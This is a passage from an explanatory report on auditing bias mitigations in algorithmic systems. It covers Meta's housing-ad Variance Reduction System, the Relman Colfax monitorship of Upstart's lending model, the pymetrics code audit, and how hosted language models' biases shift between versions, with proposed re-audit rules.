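Imana and colleagues add that Meta told neither the public nor the reviewer how strong its privacy noise was. They may be wrong about the reviewer, because Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (30 October 2024) states that the January 2023 agreement between Meta and the Justice Department defines the noise parameters. Outside researchers are in a weaker position because they can't tell whether a small discrepancy comes from noise or from biased delivery.

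### Buying the same ad twice

Imana and colleagues supplied the baseline that the official figures lacked. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, with the VRS on for one copy and off for the other. Advertisers switch the VRS on by declaring that an ad is about housing. Undeclared housing ads break Meta's rules, so the researchers instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, and falsely declared one copy in each pair as housing. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average.

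Meta tells advertisers the sex and region of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. The researchers therefore used public voter records from North Carolina. In the tests on race, they uploaded lists that combined Black voters from some regions with white voters from others, so that they could infer a viewer's race from the region. Each list had 30,000 people, balanced by race and sex.

The VRS met the settlement's requirements. For race, it reduced variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs, and to below 5% in 15 of them. For sex, there was less variance to correct, since 15 of the 18 ads were already below 5% without the VRS.

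But with the VRS on, the average number of different people who saw an ad fell by 9.82%, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. Both copies had the same budget, so the higher cost largely follows from the smaller reach. Imana and colleagues looked more closely at six pairs of ads for the hair product, whose ads would normally go mostly to Black women. In four of the six pairs, fewer people in each group saw the ad when the VRS was on.

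The test had weaknesses that the official review did not. To calculate variance, the researchers needed each ad's eligible audience, which only Meta knows. They estimated it as 42% Black and 58% white, the average audience of the ads with the VRS on. This is partly circular, because it assumes that the VRS steers ads to the right mix and then measures how close the ads came to that mix. A separate check supports the estimate, since about 43% of the uploaded people whom Meta matched to an account were Black. The findings on reach and cost don't depend on the estimate.

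To prevent the two copies of each ad from competing with each other, they were also shown to different people, so one copy may have faced more competition from other advertisers. Three repetitions with new audiences reduce this problem but do not remove it. The results also come from small, one-day campaigns in a single state. The VRS took a few hours to have an effect, so the loss of reach could differ in a month-long campaign.

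Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, where the settlement's targets don't apply. Imana and colleagues used the same method, running the hair-product ad under each label, and found a gap in the broader claim.

| How the researchers declared the ad | Share of Black users in the audience |
|---|---|
| Housing | 43–44% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| No special category | 60–65% |

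When the ad was declared as employment or credit, its variance was above 10% and it went to much the same audience as it did without the VRS. This was one ad with three audiences, so it doesn't establish how the VRS treats real job ads. But it shows that an auditor can't assume a mitigation works equally well everywhere the provider says it applies.

### Meeting the target without widening access

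Imana and colleagues argue that the settlement's measure would allow Meta to comply without giving more people access to housing ads, for three reasons.

The measure counts impressions instead of people. Suppose the eligible audience is half men and half women. If 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, each sex has half the impressions, so the variance is zero. Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people reached in each group.

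Meta could also meet a target by reducing impressions for the group that receives more of them. An ad with 1,200 impressions among men and 800 among women has a variance of 10%. If Meta cut the men's impressions to 800, the variance would fall to zero, but women would receive no more impressions than before. This is called levelling down, and the results for the hair product resemble it. A rule against reducing an ad's total impressions would help prevent it.

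Finally, coverage gives every ad equal weight. An ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million, so Meta could in theory meet its targets on small ads and leave the largest uncorrected. To estimate how much this might matter, the researchers examined about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes data. The largest 19% of the ads received 78.9% of the impressions. A platform with a coverage target of 81% could therefore exempt nearly four-fifths of all impressions.

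Imana and colleagues present this as a possibility and have no evidence that Meta did it. Guidehouse's figures are mildly reassuring, because coverage for estimated race at the 10% threshold was slightly higher among ads with more than 1,000 impressions (82.9%) than among all ads with at least 300 (81.4%). But a campaign with 1,000 impressions is still small. Guidehouse already had the impressions and variance of every ad, so it could have tested the possibility properly by calculating what share of all impressions came from ads that met the threshold.

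The researchers also tested whether balancing an ad's audience has to reduce its reach. They split an ad's $20 budget equally between four campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the results with a single campaign under the VRS, again in 36 pairs. In the large majority of cases, splitting the budget reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person. Most advertisers don't know the race of their audience, and equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions. Still, the result suggests that the higher cost per person came from the design of the VRS rather than from balancing the audience.

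Anyone with a Meta advertising account could have run these tests. They revealed a cost that Guidehouse could not have found by recalculating the figures in Meta's file. An auditor with both kinds of evidence could, for example, have asked Meta for the reach and cost of every housing ad once the paired ads showed a problem.

### The end of the settlement

Guidehouse's October 2024 report covers May to August 2024. Coverage for estimated race at the 10% threshold had risen to 83.8%, 3.7 points above the target. The report also qualifies the earlier assurance about privacy noise. Noise can make a small count negative, and Meta replaces negative counts with zero. For ads with few impressions, this replacement can lower the variance and so raise coverage. Guidehouse considered the practice reasonable and again confirmed that Meta had complied.

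This is the last of five Guidehouse reports listed on the Justice Department's case page. Guidehouse revised it in December 2024, and the Department last updated the page in January 2025. Court oversight was due to continue through 27 June 2026, so the published reports do not cover the final 22 months of the settlement. Meta's obligations applied only during the settlement's term, and the case page ends too early to show whether Meta kept the VRS afterwards.

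An outsider could investigate by repeating the paired test. If an ad declared as housing now reaches the same skewed mix of people as an undeclared copy, Meta has probably switched off or weakened the VRS.

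## Testing whether a fairer model was available: the Upstart monitorship

Suppose an auditor confirms the provider's claim that reweighting raised the invented screener's impact ratio from 0.85 to 0.90 on the same applicants. If dropping graduation year from the inputs would have raised the ratio to 0.96 with almost the same accuracy, some women are still losing interviews for no good reason. The model without graduation year is a less discriminatory alternative, one that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity.

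US law on disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be illegal because of its effects, has long taken such alternatives into account. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the first of four reports with that title by a civil rights law firm, gives the usual three steps:

1. Does the practice put a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage?
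2. If so, does the practice serve a legitimate business need?
3. If it does, could another practice serve that need with a smaller disparity?

An auditor can often answer the first question from the system's outputs. Answering the third usually requires training other models on the provider's data, since a model trained on different data might be fairer or less accurate for that reason alone. The auditor also needs the provider's measure of performance. Otherwise, the provider can reply that the alternative would not serve its business.

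### The agreement with Upstart

Upstart runs a platform that assesses and prices consumer loans for banks and other lenders. Its AI model uses credit records and less usual data, including education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, concluded that otherwise similar applicants paid more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this. In December 2020 the Center, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and Upstart appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) contains the main terms:

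- Upstart paid for the work, up to $1.75 million, and the monitor's fee could not depend on its findings.
- The monitor chose the tests. Upstart could keep its source code and algorithms secret, except for whatever the monitor reasonably needed.
- The monitor had the final say over its reports, but could not publish Upstart's results on any specific test.
- Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations. The two groups promised not to sue over the platform, but could end the agreement and go to court if Upstart refused.

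Upstart made two changes before the testing began. It started grouping colleges by their graduates' income instead of their students' average admission test scores. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same minority group. If graduates of one such college earned 10% more than the average for these colleges, the model treated them as earning 10% more than the average for all colleges.

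These two changes were bias mitigations, but the monitor tested only the model that already included them. In its second report (November 2021), Relman Colfax wrote that it did not know whether the results would have been different before the changes. The monitorship therefore produced almost no evidence about whether the two mitigations had worked, although it produced a great deal about Upstart's model.

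Relman Colfax brought in Sentrana, a machine-learning company, and the statistician Bernard Siskin. Upstart gave them data on its borrowers and applicants, labels for each person's likely race, sex and age, a list of the model's inputs, and the software that turns predictions into loan offers. The team built a copy of the model for its experiments and planned to retrain promising alternatives in Upstart's system to confirm the results. In the first proxy tests, the inputs had generic names, so the team did not fully know what each one was. Relman Colfax later wrote that the confidentiality safeguards had made the testing much slower than a company's internal tests.

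### Lower approval rates for Black applicants

Upstart's AI model predicts how likely each applicant is to default or to repay early. A pricing engine converts these predictions into an annual interest rate. The applicant gets an offer if the rate is within a lender's limits.

For approvals, the monitor used the impact ratio, but with a threshold of 0.90 instead of the usual 0.8. It argued that a stricter threshold makes sense for a fully automated model, which is easier to change and retest than a typical hiring procedure. For interest rates, it used the standardised mean difference:

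SMD = (the group's average rate − the comparison group's average rate) / the standard deviation of all rates

A disparity counted as worth investigating if the SMD was above 0.30 and the disparity was statistically significant. If Black applicants' rates averaged 22%, white applicants' averaged 20% and the standard deviation was 8 percentage points, the SMD would be 0.25, which is below the threshold.

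The monitor didn't adjust for credit scores or other ordinary lending criteria. Doing so would have meant assuming that those criteria had no fairer substitute, which the search for alternatives was meant to test.

The table gives the results for early 2021. The agreement kept the ratios themselves out of the public reports.

| Group | Approvals | Interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | Ratio below 0.90 | Less favourable, but within the threshold |
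| Women | Less favourable, but within the threshold | Less favourable, but within the threshold |
| Hispanic applicants | Favourable | Less favourable, but within the threshold |
| Asian and Pacific Islander applicants | Favourable | Favourable |
| Applicants aged 62 or over | Favourable | Favourable |

Tests on data from late 2021 and Upstart's own figures for early 2022 again showed a ratio below 0.90 only for Black applicants. Upstart called the gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

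The monitor found some pricing disparities, but none above its threshold. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) describes this as a finding of no pricing disparities. How much of a disparity appears in approvals rather than prices depends on the lender. A lender with a low maximum rate refuses applicants whom another lender would charge more, so the same predictions can produce a wider approval gap at the first lender and a wider price gap at the second. The monitor's 2021 analysis used the terms of a large lender with the highest maximum rate, so the approval gap may have been wider at other lenders.

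### No evidence of close proxies

The monitor also tested whether any of Upstart's inputs were close proxies for protected characteristics. Lenders generally may not use a protected characteristic in a credit model, or an input that is useful solely or largely because it correlates with one.

The team first trained separate models to predict each borrower's group from Upstart's inputs, and scored them with F1:

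F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of people the model assigns to a group who belong to it, and recall is the share of the group's members whom the model assigns to it. For comparison, the team also scored random guesses based on the size of each group.

| Characteristic | F1 from guessing | Best F1 from a model with all of Upstart's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Race or national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 |
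| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 |

Relman Colfax judged the gains for race and sex too small to matter in practice, and no single input stood out as a predictor of either. That judgement was fairly generous for sex, where the score rose by about 0.10.

Upstart's inputs predicted age well, partly because many credit records measure lengths of time. To test whether the inputs that best predicted age were working only as proxies for it, the team retrained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers, with and without those inputs. Within either age group, an input can't help the model by separating people under 62 from the rest. Removing the inputs still affected performance by a small but statistically significant amount in at least one of the models, so they were probably not working solely as proxies for age. As a precaution, the monitor recommended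 capping some of them more tightly. For example, a lender can treat every credit account older than ten years as ten years old. Upstart agreed to strengthen its caps.

These tests examined only the original inputs, so they could miss cases where an AI model combines several harmless inputs into something that tracks race. The definition of a close proxy is also narrow. An input that predicts default in its own right can pass even if it widens the gap between Black and white applicants. That is why the monitor could find no close proxies and still find lower approval rates for Black applicants.

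### The search for an alternative

The team looked for a fairer model by trying many combinations of Upstart's inputs and retuning the model's settings. For each candidate, it calculated the disparities and Upstart's main measure of prediction error, whose formula is confidential.

The monitor would not recommend a candidate model that performed meaningfully worse than the existing model. It also would not accept one that helped Black applicants by creating a significant disparity for another group, worsening an existing disparity, or predicting another group's risk much less accurately.

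Most candidate models made too many errors or did not improve approvals. In its third report (September 2022), Relman Colfax focused on two that did better, which it called Model 2 and Model 4.

| Compared with Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, and at least 0.90 |
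| Number of applicants who accept a loan | 3.7% higher | 10.5% higher |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Predicting who will default | About the same | Misses more defaulters, but is right more often when it predicts a default |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so either model would have increased its direct income. Lenders and investors would have borne the direct losses, though they might later have moved their money elsewhere.

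The profit estimates favour the existing model because they are calculated as if its predictions were correct, but the monitor found that all three models predicted too many defaults. Nobody knew how rejected applicants would have repaid, since the training data covered only people who had received loans. If a fairer model approved good borrowers whom Upstart had wrongly rejected, the estimates would leave out some of the benefit.

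Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete. The monitor did not want to recommend an alternative to an outdated model, so it advised Upstart to run the same kind of search on its current model and on every update. Model 2 did not prove that the updated model could be fairer. The monitor also had not checked whether Model 2 predicted risk less accurately for other groups.

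### The dispute over accuracy

Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how to decide whether an increase in error is acceptable. Both started from cross-validation, which splits the data into equal parts, trains a model on all but one, and tests it on the part left out. Repeating this for every part gives several measurements of error.

The monitor examined how much the existing model's error varied. With five parts, the standard error of the average error was about 10 points. On similar data, the average would therefore fall within 10 points of the original about 68% of the time, and within 20 points about 95% of the time. The monitor chose the narrower range, which included Model 2 but not Model 4.

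Upstart compared the two models on the same parts of the data and calculated the difference for each part. An invented example shows that the two methods can reach opposite conclusions.

| Part of the data | Existing model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 972 | 977 | 5 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,004 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,028 | 1,034 | 6 |
| 4 | 986 | 990 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,014 | 1,019 | 5 |
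| Average | 1,000 | 1,004.8 | 4.8 |

The existing model's results have a standard deviation of 22.1 points. Dividing by the square root of 5 gives a standard error of 9.9, so the monitor would accept an average increase of 4.8. But the individual increases are all between 4 and 6, and their standard error is only 0.4. By Upstart's method, the alternative is almost certainly less accurate, so Upstart would reject it.

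Upstart's method is better at showing whether two models differ, for the same reason that an auditor should run both versions of the screener on the same applicants. But the monitor wanted to know whether the difference was large enough to matter once the model was in use.

It supported its position with an experiment in which the team trained two simplified models on loans made before December 2018, one of them designed to reduce the disparity for Black borrowers. On other loans from the same period, the fairer model's error was 8.9 points higher than the other model's. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the fairer model did better on two of the five parts of that data. This suggests that small differences in error seen during development may largely disappear on later loans. But the later data covered a single quarter, and the team had used data up to early 2021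 to choose which inputs to remove, which could have helped the fairer model.

Upstart replied that the monitor's method was statistically unsound and would reduce accuracy too much. It also argued that it differs from a traditional bank because its business depends on offering the most accurate predictions possible, and because the lenders and investors who supply its money are highly sensitive to errors.

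In its fourth report (March 2024), Relman Colfax answered that developers tune a model to do well on their chosen measure, so a fairer alternative will often score slightly worse on that measure. A company that accepts no loss will rarely, if ever, adopt an alternative, and its fairness testing risks becoming "window-dressing". But the monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart. Some courts require an alternative to be "equally effective", while others ask only whether it would serve the organisation's legitimate needs.

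The monitor was right that a detectable loss can be trivial, but its range is a poor measure of how large a loss a business can bear. With the 15 parts that Upstart used, the range would have shrunk to about 5 points, and Model 2 would only just have fallen inside it. A lender with more data would generally get a narrower range, so it would have to give up less accuracy, even if the same error cost it no more than it cost other lenders.

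A better limit would be based on the losses in accuracy that a company already tolerates. Relman Colfax reports that some lenders consider a model acceptable if one common accuracy measure drops by no more than 5% on later data, and apply the same limit to fairer alternatives. Upstart typically replaced a model only if the new one reduced its error by at least one point, which suggests that it considered smaller gains not worth a replacement. An auditor should ask the provider to name an acceptable loss before the search begins, when nobody knows which candidates the limit would exclude.

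### What Upstart changed

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations. It improved the fairness tests it runs before every model update, began searching for alternatives whenever a group's impact ratio fell below 0.90, and introduced the monitor's proxy tests. But it rejected the monitor's range, and the monitorship ended in March 2024 without a compromise.

Upstart also reported that it had developed its own way to find fairer models. The method, adversarial debiasing, uses a second model to detect disparities in the first and feeds the result back into training. Because of the method's operational costs, Upstart planned to use it against disparate impact only when a group's ratio fell below 0.80. For ratios between 0.80 and 0.90, it planned to keep a more traditional search. The monitor recommended using adversarial debiasing in both ranges if it was effective.

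The monitor saw a summary of Upstart's findings but did not validate the method. It also did not verify Upstart's statement that its stricter accuracy rule could still lead to substantial improvements. An auditor should treat both the findings and the statement as claims that still need testing. A list of the alternatives Upstart had found since 2022 would be useful evidence if it showed each one's effect on approvals and error, and whether Upstart had adopted it.

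### Predicting a large model's limits from small ones

Few people who suspect discrimination could arrange a study like this. A claimant in a US discrimination case generally has to prove that a fairer alternative exists, but may not have the money to train a large model, and courts may treat the provider's model and data as trade secrets. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) propose a way to show, without building a better model, that one is possible.

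Their method relies on a Pareto frontier, a curve that gives the lowest error achievable for each size of disparity. If a provider's model lies well above the curve, another model could reduce the disparity without increasing the error. Finding the curve normally requires training many models as large as the disputed one. Cen, Karthik and colleagues instead derived a scaling law, a formula that shows how an upper bound on the curve changes with model size and the amount of training data.

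For the screener, the work would go as follows:

1. The auditor obtains test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and how much data the provider used to train it.
2. The auditor trains as few as seven small models on the sample.
3. The auditor uses their results to fit the unknown quantities in the formula.
4. The auditor enters the size of the real model and its training set, and reads off what a model on that scale should be able to achieve.

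The method measures disparity as the difference between two groups' selection rates. It measures error with binary cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily:

loss = the average of −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a suitable applicant and 0 for an unsuitable one, and p is the model's estimated probability that the applicant is suitable. Suppose the screener has a loss of 0.40 and a gap of 9 percentage points between men and women. If the fitted curve predicts that a model of the same size could reach the same loss with a gap of 4 points, the auditor has evidence that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Because the formula gives an upper bound, a screener below the curve could still have a better alternative.

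The formula depends on an assumption about the process that generates the data and another that the best possible models have a certain symmetry. In small experiments on synthetic data, Cen, Karthik and colleagues found that the scaling law held even when the exact conditions of their theory did not. This is encouraging, but synthetic data may be simpler than data from real applications, and the experiments don't show that the method would correctly predict the limits of a commercial hiring or lending model. A provider could also mislead the auditor with an unrepresentative sample or a false figure for the model's size.

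The method would not have settled the Upstart dispute by itself. Upstart's error measure combined default with early repayment, while the formula covers yes-or-no predictions scored by cross-entropy. A version adapted to Upstart's measure could have shown whether a fairer model existed with no loss of accuracy. Such a model would have satisfied even Upstart's rule. If every fairer model was less accurate, the two sides would still have had to agree on how much loss was acceptable.

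### US law on lending in late 2026

The federal rule behind much of the monitor's argument has since changed. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. Under the regulation's official commentary, a practice was potentially illegal if a lender could reasonably meet its business need as well by means with a less disparate impact. In April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule expressly eliminates disparate impact from the regulation, effective 21 July 2026.

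Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Finalizes Regulation B Subpart A Rule Largely as Proposed* (2026) reports that the Bureau made only clarifying edits after receiving about 64,500 comments. The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, which offer credit to disadvantaged groups. During the monitorship, Upstart had proposed such a program that would offer some applicants lower rates, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to work on it.

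Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued to overturn the CFPB's rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such case. The Legal Defense Fund, a party to the Upstart agreement, is representing the plaintiffs with the National Consumer Law Center. The rule changed the regulation but not the Act, so the courts may have to decide whether the Act covers disparate impact.

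The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under it. The CFPB's rule doesn't change that ruling. Intentional discrimination remains illegal under both Acts, so a lender still has a clear legal reason to test for close proxies. For an ordinary personal loan, an auditor who wants the lender to search for a less discriminatory alternative can no longer cite Regulation B and may need a voluntary agreement like Upstart's.

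## Confirming that the mitigation runs in the deployed system

Upstart tests each new version of its model for fairness before releasing it. Such a test covers the model the provider intends to deploy, with settings and test data the provider chose. The system applicants encounter may differ because an old version is still on some servers, an employer has changed the passing score, or an engineer turned off a filter during an outage and forgot to turn it back on. The auditor therefore also needs records from the system in use and an output test to confirm them.

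### Records and tests for each failure

| What went wrong | Record that reveals it | Output test that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining skipped the mitigation | The training code, and the log of the training run | Train a copy without the mitigation, and see whether the deployed model behaves like it |
| The employer is running a different version | The version identifier stored with each decision, and the release history | Run logged applications through the audited version and compare the decisions |
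| The employer changed the passing score | The dated history of the employer's settings | Recalculate the impact ratio from the logged scores, using the new passing score |
| Someone switched off a filter | The configuration history, and the filter's own log | Submit résumés that the filter should alter |
| The applicants differ from those in the test | The decision log, with dates, jobs and totals for each group | Run the new applicants through both the baseline and the mitigated version |

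Comparing individual decisions takes far fewer applicants than measuring the ratio again. In the earlier side-by-side test of the invented screener, versions 1 and 2 disagreed on 470 of 5,000 women, or 9.4%. Suppose an employer is still running version 1 by mistake. If the auditor takes 50 women's applications from the decision log and runs them through version 2, the chance of finding at least one different decision is over 99%. If version 1 handles only a fifth of the applications, the auditor needs about 160 for a 95% chance. These figures assume that the screener always gives the same answer to the same résumé. With a language model, the auditor first has to measure how often the same version gives different answers to the same résumé.

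A version name such as "screener-2" can stay the same after someone replaces the model file. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from the file. It is more reliable than a version name because, in practice, any change to the file produces a different hash.

Employers often control the passing score, and their settings may be hard to obtain, as in the Workday case. The passing score affects the ratio of women's pass rate to men's. For example, if men's and women's scores both follow bell curves, a screener with a ratio of 0.90 when it passes 28% of men would have a ratio of about 0.84 when it passes 5% of them. If the log contains each applicant's score and not just the result, the auditor can recalculate the ratio for a different passing score without running the model.

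Filters usually leave records that an auditor can count. Suppose the screener deletes names before the model reads a résumé. If the decision log has 10,000 applications and the filter's log has 8,600, then 1,400 probably bypassed the filter. The auditor can confirm this by testing pairs of résumés that differ only in the name. With the filter on, both résumés in a pair should get exactly the same score.

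A change in applicants is harder to spot because every setting can still be correct. It is one possible reason the bias reversed in Amsterdam's pilot.

### The code audit of pymetrics

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers from Northeastern University checked in summer 2020 whether pymetrics, a game-based hiring company, carried out its fairness step. Pymetrics claimed that every model it deployed had an impact ratio of at least 0.8. Its data scientists looked for a combination of game results that predicted job performance well with little disparity. They then tested the model on a separate group of past players, usually more than 10,000, whose sex and race they knew. If the model failed, they retrained it, and if no model passed, they deployed nothing.

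The auditors spent a day with staff and received internal documents, source code and eight notebooks. A notebook is a file in which a data scientist runs each step of building a model and sees the results. One of the eight was a blank template and seven came from completed projects, including one that came with all its data. Pymetrics had picked five of the seven at random from the previous six months, and another because the client had asked for extensive changes to the fairness test. After their analysis, the auditors watched a data scientist train, test and deploy a model to confirm that staff used the same process in practice.

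| Question | How the auditors tested it | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code calculate the impact ratio correctly? | They read the code | Yes, for both sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do the models use sex or race as an input? | They checked the code and training data | No |
| Can biased training data get past the fairness test? | They fed the system manipulated data | They found no way to do it |
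| Can staff release a biased model by mistake or on purpose? | They examined the release procedure | The software allowed it, but two people had to review each model |
| Does the treatment of missing data distort the test? | They filled the gaps in other ways and repeated the test | Missing data differed between groups, but the model they tested still passed |

For the third question, the auditors considered how a dishonest client might supply data from employees of only one demographic group, or have one employee play the games 50 times as 50 invented people. Every path through the notebook's code still led to the fairness test, and the code either corrected the bias or failed the model.

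On the fourth question, the audit found that the software did not stop a data scientist from uploading a model without testing it for bias, and the production system did not repeat the test. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. Wilson and colleagues considered this reasonable protection, since two people would have to collude to release a biased model deliberately. The executive summary of the auditors' report to the company, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues), mentions the checklist but not the lack of a safeguard in the software.

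An auditor who finds such a gap can ask for the completed checklists and compare them with the list of deployed models. A model without a checklist may not have been tested. A better long-term solution is for the production system to reject any model that lacks a passing test result.

### Who paid, and what the audit left out

Pymetrics paid the university $104,465 in three instalments. Wilson and colleagues say they received all of it before delivering their findings, so the company could not make payment depend on a good result. They didn't tell pymetrics in advance which tests they would run, and they kept the right to publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. According to the team's web page, *Algorithm Audits*, the lead auditor also agreed not to work for a competitor. Four of the paper's eight authors were pymetrics employees, but the paper states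 that these four did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

*Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, an analysis from the US research institute Brookings, rates the audit as much more thorough than one of HireVue, another hiring company, whose auditor examined only documents about a single assessment. But it points out that the Northeastern team published no bias statistics for finished models. It also warns that auditors who depend on their clients for income have an incentive to be lenient. It advises auditors in general not to assume good faith. Wilson and colleagues had assumed it when they accepted the code and data of the company they were auditing as representative.

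The audit's most serious limitation is that it covered only tests before release. Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 positions. Both findings can be true, since a model can pass on a balanced group of past players and fail on the people who apply for a particular job. Differences in employers' passing scores can't explain the 82 cases, because Bommasani and colleagues applied the same cut-off to every model. It is more likely that the real applicants differed from the test group, although some models may have skipped the test or had a customised one.

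Pymetrics told the auditors that it also tested models on real applicants after release and replaced any that failed. Wilson and colleagues did not audit this process. The most useful records would be the results of those later tests for the 82 positions and the date of each replacement.

In August 2022, Harver announced that it had completed its purchase of pymetrics (Harver, 2022). Harver's *Understanding Your Assessment* states that BABL AI, an auditing firm, audits the pymetrics tool every year under New York City's law. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) covers disparate impact, governance and risk assessment. Such audits don't have to inspect the code that is supposed to reduce bias. Wilson and colleagues made no claims about later versions, so their findings don't show that the fairness step still runs as it did in 2020.

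### How much a model can change under the same name

Pymetrics trained its own models and decided when to replace them, but a provider that builds a screener on another company's language model has less control over both. Facchini's 13-month study of startup investments measured the consequences for models from five providers.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the only original model still available after a year, under an identifier for a fixed, dated version. Facchini sent it identical prompts in September 2025 and September 2026, and repeated the test five weeks later. The table gives each effect as the difference between average investments, divided by the standard deviation. A positive number means the first group received more.

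| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite and other universities | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Women and men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French and white American names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese and US universities | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British and US universities | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The advantage of an elite university fell from about €17,000 to €13,000, on an average investment of about €120,000. The advantage of a French name disappeared. If the model had not changed, a difference this large in the overall pattern would occur by chance about one time in 200. The evidence for any single effect is weaker because the test used only 36 founder names. None of the individual changes remained significant after Facchini accounted for the small number of names and the number of comparisons.

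Facchini could not establish the cause. OpenAI might have changed how it ran the model or replaced it, and the 2025 responses included no record of which model had produced them.

A version record might not have settled the matter. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 returned the same model name in September and October 2026, but its advantage for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88. In money terms, it nearly doubled, from about €37,000 to €71,000. Facchini repeated each test only once, so this may be ordinary variation between runs. Either way, an audit result that can vary this much in five weeks is a problem for an employer.

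Replacement models could also show an old bias in a new way. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its 2026 successor did so 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, the gap in the amount fell from about €30,400 to €9,400. An auditor who rechecked only the amounts would have reported an improvement. If a screener both scores and rejects applicants, the auditor should therefore recheck both the scores and the rejections.

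Elite founders had an advantage in all 16 of Facchini's tests on the original startup pitch, so the old audits still showed which bias to look for, even though its size had changed.

### How much warning providers give

Facchini also read the documentation and terms of the five providers and of Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models. The table covers models in general release and is current as of 29 October 2026.

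| Company | Minimum notice in its documentation | Notice it gave for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | It had not retired the model |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect to another model | Facchini found only the removal date |
| Google | None | 3.5 months |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes to a particular model. Facchini read only public documents, so large customers may have better terms.

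AI companies also make changes without retiring a model. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed this in a changelog, which a screener's provider might miss. OpenAI warns in its documentation that infrastructure changes, which it makes a few times a year, can alter a model's output. In July 2026, Anthropic added a new safety filter to Claude Fable 5 without changing its weights.

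### A rule for re-auditing

Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the model changes, rather than at fixed intervals. This makes sense for announced changes, but providers don't always announce changes in how they run a model, so the auditor also needs to run a small test regularly.

How much the auditor rechecks after a change should depend on how much of the earlier evidence the change can invalidate. Retraining the model can alter every decision, so the earlier results no longer apply. Changing the passing score doesn't alter the model, so the auditor can calculate the effect from stored scores.

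| Check | When to do it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The provider retrains or replaces the model, changes the mitigation, or offers the system for a new kind of job | Run the old version, the new version and the new version without its mitigation on the same applicants. Repeat the tests for every group and job, and for side effects |
| Partial | Someone changes the passing score, instructions or a filter, the provider announces a change in how the model runs, or the mix of applicants shifts | Repeat the tests that the change could affect |
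| Routine | Every month, even if nobody has reported a change | Run a fixed set of résumés and compare the results with the previous month's |

A partial or routine check should lead to a full one if the result changes by more than an agreed limit. The auditor can set the limit by running the fixed set several times in the same week. If the gap between men and women varies by half a percentage point across those runs, a later change of two points is worth investigating. When the instructions change, the auditor has to test with the employer's real prompt, because Karvonen and Marks found that details about the company could bring a bias back.

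To make these checks possible, the provider should supply:

- **Notice before a change.** It should include the date, the old and new identifiers, and a description of what will change. Both versions should stay available for long enough to complete a full check. If that takes six weeks, Together AI's two to three weeks are not enough.
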